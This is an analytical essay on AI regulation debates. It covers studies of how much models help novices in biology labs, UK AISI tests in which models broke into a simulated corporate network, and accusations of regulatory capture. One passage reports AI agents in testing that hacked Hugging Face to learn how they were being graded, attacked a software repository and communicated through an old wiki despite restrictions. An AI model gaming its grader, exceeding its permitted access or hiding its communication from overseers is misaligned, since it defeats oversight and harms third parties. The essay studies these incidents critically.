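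Making and releasing a dangerous virus with a model's help is also a crime, punishable in the United States by life in prison, but the punishment would come after people had died. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on the materials, for example by having companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. They argue that such defences work against every attacker, including those who never use AI, and that AI is no more to blame for bioterrorism than the internet is, since information about biological weapons is already online.

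Screening is worth having whichever side is right about AI. But it works only if nearly every supplier does it, and the 2025 American plan covers only federally funded buyers. The comparison with the internet is an argument about marginal risk, so it holds only as long as a model gives little more help than a search engine.

A developer can take precautions against biological weapons that would be useless against the fraud. It can test whether the model helps with specialized tasks, leave some knowledge out of the training data, and watch for suspicious users. In September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The account is Anthropic's own, and "could support" is a cautious phrase. Still, a DNA supplier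 would have learned nothing unless the scientists had placed an order. Duties on the developer fail, however, if people can get the same help from an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

### What models add to a novice in the laboratory

The early studies tested planning on paper. In January 2024 RAND, an American research institute, reported that teams planning a biological attack with a chatbot produced plans no more workable than teams with only the internet. The same month, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, giving half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In 2024, then, the evidence on biology favored opponents of safety laws.

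The largest public experiment since then, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone on tasks that together model the making of a virus, using a harmless virus, in 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. About half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and the others had only the internet.

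Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the central tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. But the people with models had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and 69 per cent of them grew cells successfully, against 55 per cent of the others. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

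That range is wide because so few people finished. Even if ten people with models had completed the central tasks, twice as many as without them, the difference would not have been statistically significant. A trial would need about 500 people to have a good chance of detecting a doubling. The result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but poor evidence that they had no effect.

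Models helped far more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

One explanation for the gap between the two studies is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only by doing laboratory work. Another is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for one of the tasks. The original analysis implied that 56 people had chosen the right materials and 12 of them had succeeded, a rate of 21 per cent, so poor laboratory skill seemed to be the main obstacle. According to the notebooks,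 only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, which raises the success rate for that step to 41 per cent.

The 29 may have been the most able participants, so the second figure probably overstates how well the others would have done with good advice. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025, and they expect a new trial to find a larger effect. Some of these researchers work at SecureBio, which studies biological threats. A week earlier, SecureBio scientists had argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

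A prediction about a trial is still not a result. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far the usual tests are from estimating real danger. An attacker would have to do much more than complete the tasks in either study. The evidence for a law requiring developers to test for biological dangers is stronger than it was in 2024, but it doesn't yet prove that any public model would let a novice make a weapon.

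### How fast hacking ability grew

By the autumn of 2026, the finding by Kapoor and his colleagues that open models added little to the danger of hacking was out of date. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared two OpenAI models on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14 per cent of the easy challenges and 17 per cent of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent and 39 per cent. Neither solved any in the hardest category, Elite.

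The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs longer tests in which a model has to break into a whole simulated company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one, on a small and weakly defended network. AISI then built harder networks. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

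Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it contains no weaknesses planted for the attacker to find. The models started with access to the network but no passwords, and had to gain administrative control of the research section.

The models received no other instructions. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs. That result is consistent with any true success rate above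 about 78 per cent.

Several test conditions favoured the attacker:

- AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not describe the versions that the public can use, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) makes clear.
- Security software ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to an attack.
- One of Windows' own protections was off for technical reasons, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
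- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as computers inside the network, so they could skip part of the break-in.
- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks. It also had none of the old, forgotten equipment that attackers often exploit, which probably made it harder in that respect.

Zorz adds that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved the models' results. The experiment establishes that these models can carry out original attacks on a well-designed network that nobody is actively defending, but not what they would do against an alert security team. AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI uses that rating for a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or carry out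 new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

By then models had also attacked real targets. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Others attacked a public software repository and used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions. A law aimed at harmful users would have punished nobody, because the agents were still in testing and no criminal customer was using them.

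Duties on developers cannot contain these abilities for long either. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by six to ten months, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. AISI warns that open models may take longer to match the more recent jumps, which would give defenders a longer head start.

### Who changed their minds

In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan revised part of their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in one field, such as hacking, while remaining mediocre in others.

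Their 2025 essay called restrictions on hacking tools counterproductive "unless this offense-defense balance changes". They now think it plausible that AI will upset that balance, and they think there is enough evidence for urgent action. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do and to meet standards for how they organize safety internally. Those standards would apply before any customer used the model, so two of the best-known advocates of regulating use had accepted some regulation of development three months before AISI published its result.

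They did not accept the whole case for safety laws. They still prefer to identify particular dangers and defend against each, and they think money spent on controlling agents will do more good than money spent on giving them better aims. They think existing control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. They also think the incident supports their claim that trouble appears gradually, since the agents were poor at hiding their tracks and were caught long before they could do serious harm. That describes these agents fairly, but people can only judge from the agents they caught.

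Many cybersecurity specialists simply concluded that OpenAI had been negligent. This does little to support the case against regulation, because safety laws are meant to prevent carelessness by developers.

Other critics were unmoved. Amber Sinha, a technology policy writer, said alarms like September's had come at least once a year since the pause letter of 2023. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) argues that terms such as "super intelligence" distort people's understanding of computer systems and mislead legislators. Sinha wants effective regulation without the mythology. The point about language is reasonable, but the agents entered Hugging Face's systems whatever one calls them. Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, still thought in October that the "doomers" were wrong, according to *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026). David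 Sacks also dismissed the alarm.

People who believe AI is dangerous do not necessarily support safety laws. Some reject the comparison with normal technology but still oppose a slowdown. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI is so exceptional that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

### What would settle it

A new laboratory trial with 2026 models would be the most useful test for biology. If several hundred novices took part and those with models succeeded two or three times as often, it would be hard to argue that a model helps no more than the internet does. If the two groups did equally well again, supporters would have to give more weight to the physical obstacles, and screening DNA orders would look like a better use of effort than testing models.

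For hacking, AISI could repeat Zero Energy with defenders who respond and with the models' safeguards switched on. If the models succeeded against active defenders, that would undermine the hope that ordinary security is enough. If the defenders stopped them, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for strengthening the targets. Safeguards that held would strengthen the case for requiring developers to use them. Records of real attacks matter more than these tests. If open models reached the ability of GPT-6.2 Astra and serious break-ins did not increase over the following year, supporters of regulation would have overestimated the danger. A wave of attacks that came faster than defenders could make repairs would meet the condition that Narayanan and Kapoor set in 2025.

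It is harder to say what would change anyone's mind about loss of control. Opponents of regulation can blame each incident on poor security, and supporters can read a quiet year as a sign that the models have learned to hide. An agent that evaded competent safeguards, or hid its actions for months, would be evidence against the opponents' explanation. The supporters' explanation would be weaker if years of close monitoring of capable agents found nothing and outsiders were free to check the records. Much of this evidence exists only inside the companies, so collecting it would require some regulation of development.

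## Who gains from regulation? Accusations of capture on both sides

Someone who accepts that AI is dangerous may still reject a safety law if it seems to protect the companies that asked for it. Opponents have said that safety laws do this since 2023, when Andreessen and others accused the leading laboratories of promoting fear so that rules would shut out rivals. Supporters reply that companies capture the state when they defeat or weaken such laws.

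### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971, arguing that established firms want rules that newcomers cannot afford to meet, and often get them. Later scholars added the opposite case, in which companies get rules that are too weak. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls this corrosive capture.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture in a way that covers both sides' accusations. A policy counts as capture only if it harms the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers through some identifiable channel. Showing that a law is harmful, or that companies lobbied for it, is therefore not enough to establish capture.

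*Law Proofing the Future* explains why AI is prone to capture. The technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know far more than officials do, so officials ask them for advice. The two accusations predict different things:

| | Rules that shut out rivals | Rules that are too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratories lobby for | Costly, binding duties | Voluntary or light duties |
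| As a bill moves forward | Heavy duties survive, and small firms get no exemption | Duties disappear after companies object |
| Once the law takes effect | Fewer new competitors and open models | Companies change little |

A company might also do both, weakening a bill and then supporting what is left because a rival would find it harder to comply. Defining the public interest is a harder problem. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Someone who thinks SB 1047 was a bad bill cannot call its defeat capture, however much its opponents spent.

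### Fixed costs

The accusation that safety rules shut out rivals starts from sound economics. A fixed cost stays the same however much a company sells, so a small company must recover more of it from each customer. Training a model is a very large fixed cost. A company that spends $500 million on a model and has 100 million customers must recover $5 from each, while a rival that spends the same and has 5 million customers must recover $100.

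For this reason Vipra and Korinek (2023) conclude in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. They expect strong competition among less capable models. They list capture among the dangers of concentration, but think that a dominant company might take more care over safety than companies in a race. On balance they favour regulation, because customers with no alternative cannot punish a careless supplier.

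The market would tend towards concentration even without a safety law, so the question is how much a law adds. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strict duties that the European Parliament wanted for foundation models. It assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for at least three months per model, at San Francisco salaries, and would also pay for outside evaluations and documentation.

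| Operations used in training | Total investment | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34 per cent |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42 per cent |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07 per cent |

Proportionally, the burden on the smallest model is 19 times the burden on the largest, as expected when costs are fixed. The Future Society still called the costs negligible. But its totals include €41 million for staff at every model size, a figure based on half of OpenAI's 2022 wage bill. Mistral, with at most 22 employees in mid-2023, would have spent far less. Without staff costs, the smallest model costs about €19 million, and compliance comes to about 4 per cent. That would be a nuisance for a start-up but probably wouldn't stop it, and the final Act exempts models of this size from the testing duties anyway.

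Higher estimates concern AI systems for uses such as hiring and credit. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that the AI Act could account for up to 17 per cent of a system's cost. Germany's statistics office expected a high-risk system to need roughly $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year afterwards, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*.

Much of the early disagreement over such figures was about whether to count the quality-management system, which costs hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that the Center for Data Innovation's study counted it, while the European Commission left it out because most companies making AI systems already had one. That assumption is fair for Siemens but not for a new start-up, so small firms have a stronger complaint about the high-risk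 rules than about the frontier rules.

In the United States, the Biden administration proposed that frontier developers report quarterly to the Commerce Department. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (American Enterprise Institute, 2025), Rinehart calculates that the official estimate amounts to 333 hours a year for each of up to 15 companies. Three trade groups called this far too low. Rinehart asked three chatbots to estimate the first year's work, and their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, but even 1,140 hours would cost only $114,000 at $100 an hour, roughly the wage Rinehart quotes for lawyers.

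Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act targets small developers. If a company just above their $500 million revenue threshold spent the €1.4 million that The Future Society estimated for the largest models, it would lose about 0.3 per cent of its revenue. Imposing so small a cost on a competitor is an implausible reason to spend years promoting fear of extinction.

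A licence is different because a company must wait for it. A start-up that spends $20 million a month and has nothing to sell would lose $60 million during a three-month review, while an established company would keep earning from its existing models. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal therefore deserved more suspicion than SB 53 does. But even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, says that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep out competitors. It expresses more concern that professionals whose work AI threatens, such as teachers, doctors and lawyers, might use a regulator to protect their own work.

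### Start-ups and open models since the laws took effect

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and SB 53 since January 2026. Nobody seems to have measured their effect on start-ups, and measuring it would be hard. Hardly any start-up has to obey the frontier duties in full, so the effect would be indirect, and AI investment has grown so fast that a small loss would not show.

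Open releases are easier to track, and OpenAI and the Chinese companies have continued to make them. Meta became more selective about them, but Zuckerberg announced this before either law applied and gave safety as the reason.

Meta's licence for its open Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, denied companies based in the EU the right to use the image-reading versions directly. Meta had earlier blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation for a similar decision, though its main complaint then was about data protection. These decisions are evidence that European law can reduce access to open models, but they are weak evidence about the effect of safety duties, which did not yet apply.

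A barrier could still arise by accident. The EU's threshold covers more models than the Code of Practice was meant for, according to interface, a European think tank. Some of the affected developers are well behind the frontier. The AI Futures blog, whose authors favour strong regulation, points out that such developers can ask the AI Office for an exemption and that the Code accepts lighter measures from them. Whether that works in practice depends on the AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026.

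### What the companies asked for

The largest developers mostly opposed strict bills, such as SB 1047, and accepted milder ones, such as SB 53 and the rewritten RAISE Act. Mistral responded to the EU AI Act in much the same way. If the leading developers wanted rules to keep out rivals, they would probably have fought for the strict versions.

The pattern fits corrosive capture better, because duties kept disappearing after companies objected, but it does not prove it. Newsom and Hochul had their own reasons for wanting lighter laws, and some of the deleted duties, such as SB 1047's early certificate, made little sense. Illinois also fits this explanation less well, since OpenAI endorsed a law there with compulsory outside audits.

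A former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested another motive. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it pays nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. This motive fits SB 53 well. Anthropic published a safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, but xAI published none until August 2025, according to the AI Futures blog. Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, similarly expected big companies to have little trouble with nearly all of the EU's draft duties for the riskiest models.

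Such a law gives Anthropic an advantage over xAI. But xAI is a multibillion-dollar company, and the law's supporters specifically wanted the companies with the weakest precautions to improve. If they were right about the danger, the law served both Anthropic and the public, which is not capture under Wei and colleagues' definition.

### What researchers have found about influence

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024, four of them in Europe. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, foundations and advocacy groups, but no one then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They asked what outcomes the industry wanted and how it pursued them, then counted the interviews in which each channel of influence came up.

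Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, lobbying and similar advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. For example, interviewees described companies setting the agenda by telling policymakers that regulation would make America lose a race with China. Most interviewees feared that this influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and one, an economist, said that talk of barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs.

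Most interviewees did not think that the industry had already captured American policy. The study reflects the views of informed outsiders early in 2024, before any American state had passed a frontier AI law. The number of interviews in which a channel of influence came up does not measure how much it affected decisions, and people inside the companies might have described the same events differently.

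Yew and Judge looked at the companies' technical work instead of their lobbying. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, borrow a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu drew in 2003 while studying music-sharing software. Some technology helps a company avoid an existing law, and some helps it shape the next one. Encryption can do the former, for instance when a company argues that encrypted data no longer counts as personal data. Yew and Judge put three pillars of AI safety in the latter group:

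- Publishing a model openly can support a claim to exemption. Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final Act exempts much of it. The AI Alliance asked for exceptions throughout SB 1047.
- Testing models for dangerous abilities can support voluntary promises. Companies describe the tests as rigorous enough to rely on, but also as too new for legislators to write into law. Anthropic wrote about SB 1047 that the young state of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".
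- Training one AI system to supervise another can make human oversight look unnecessary, and can blur who is responsible when something goes wrong.

Companies do make both arguments about testing, and the two are in tension. But the tests could be good enough to be worth requiring and still too crude for legislators to specify in detail, which is roughly how SB 53 treats them. Volunteers as well as Google wanted the open-source exemption. Yew and Judge acknowledge that the techniques may work as advertised, and they do not measure whether any of the techniques changed a law. Their account also conflicts with the opponents' charge, because the safety talk they describe made regulation lighter.

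*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) makes the most forceful accusation against the industry and calls the problem an emergency. The researchers identified 27 ways companies gain influence and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common justifications. But their categories include disputed readings of copyright and labour law, which need not involve influencing policymakers, and news articles overrepresent conflict. Birhane and colleagues state that their study does not measure how much capture occurs.

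When an American agency considers a rule, anyone can send comments, and some scholars suspect that companies use them to overwhelm officials with technical material. In the newest study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) test this directly. They gathered 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, used a language model to extract every source the comments cited, and checked its work against comments they had marked by hand.

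Businesses cited fewer sources than every other type of organization. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil-society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. About half of the comments from businesses cited the company's own work, a similar share to other groups. Thirty-eight commenters accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations, and only 10 of them were businesses.

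Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone. They add that this result is hard to reconcile with the industry's demands for evidence-based policy. They could not tell whether any comment changed a decision, and most of the proposals have not become rules. A company that can meet officials in person also has less need to persuade them in writing.

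### Money and motive

Both sides also argue about each other's funding. A funder's interests are a reason to check an argument, but they don't make it false. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon support Brookings, yet it published Vipra and Korinek's proposal that governments may need to regulate leading AI developers like public utilities. Funding matters more when outsiders cannot check a claim. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, but it published its assumptions, so anyone can remove the staff costs and see what changes.

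In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was paying for fellows who worked on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would steer legislators towards focusing on distant catastrophes and supporting licences that would help the leading laboratories. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Horizon's director denied that the fellows pursued any particular policy agenda.

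The report showed that Open Philanthropy had paid for access, and it was fair to disclose the link to Anthropic. It did not show that a fellow had changed a bill, and Congress has never passed a licensing requirement for AI models. Companies such as Google and Microsoft also funded congressional staff, according to a *Politico* article from later that year cited by Wei and colleagues. The lead researcher on their own study held a fellowship at RAND, which received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, and the paper credits only "gifts from RAND supporters".

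David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation of capture on 14 October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay comparing advanced AI to a creature in the dark that people should be afraid of. Sacks replied on social media that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and said it was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

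A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company would prefer a national standard, that SB 53 exempted smaller companies, and that start-ups were among its most important customers. He wrote that damaging them would make no sense.

Sacks was partly right about Anthropic's influence. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and it has since given $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. But most of the AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 had nothing to do with frontier models, so Anthropic cannot have been mainly responsible for them. Clark had also written in 2024 that he was wary of licensing, the rule most likely to protect incumbents. Amodei's point about the exemption holds whatever his motives, because the exemption is written in the law. Similarly, Sacks's investments in AI do not refute his charge.

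In the same month, several nonprofits revealed that OpenAI had sent them subpoenas, legal demands for documents, in its litigation with Elon Musk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy had delivered one to his home during dinner, and that it asked for his private messages about the bill with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, also received one. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics while the bill was still before the legislature.

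Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether Musk was behind them. Encode denied that Musk funded it. Joshua Achiam, also an OpenAI executive, wrote that the episode "doesn't seem great".

OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk's money, since he was suing the company and had backed SB 1047, which Encode also sponsored. The company's reason for requesting messages about SB 53 is less clear, because the bill had no bearing on whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk. Legal demands can also be expensive for a small nonprofit to answer, whatever the sender intends. If Musk had paid for Encode's campaign, legislators would have had good reason to want to know, but they would still have had to decide whether companies should publish safety plans.
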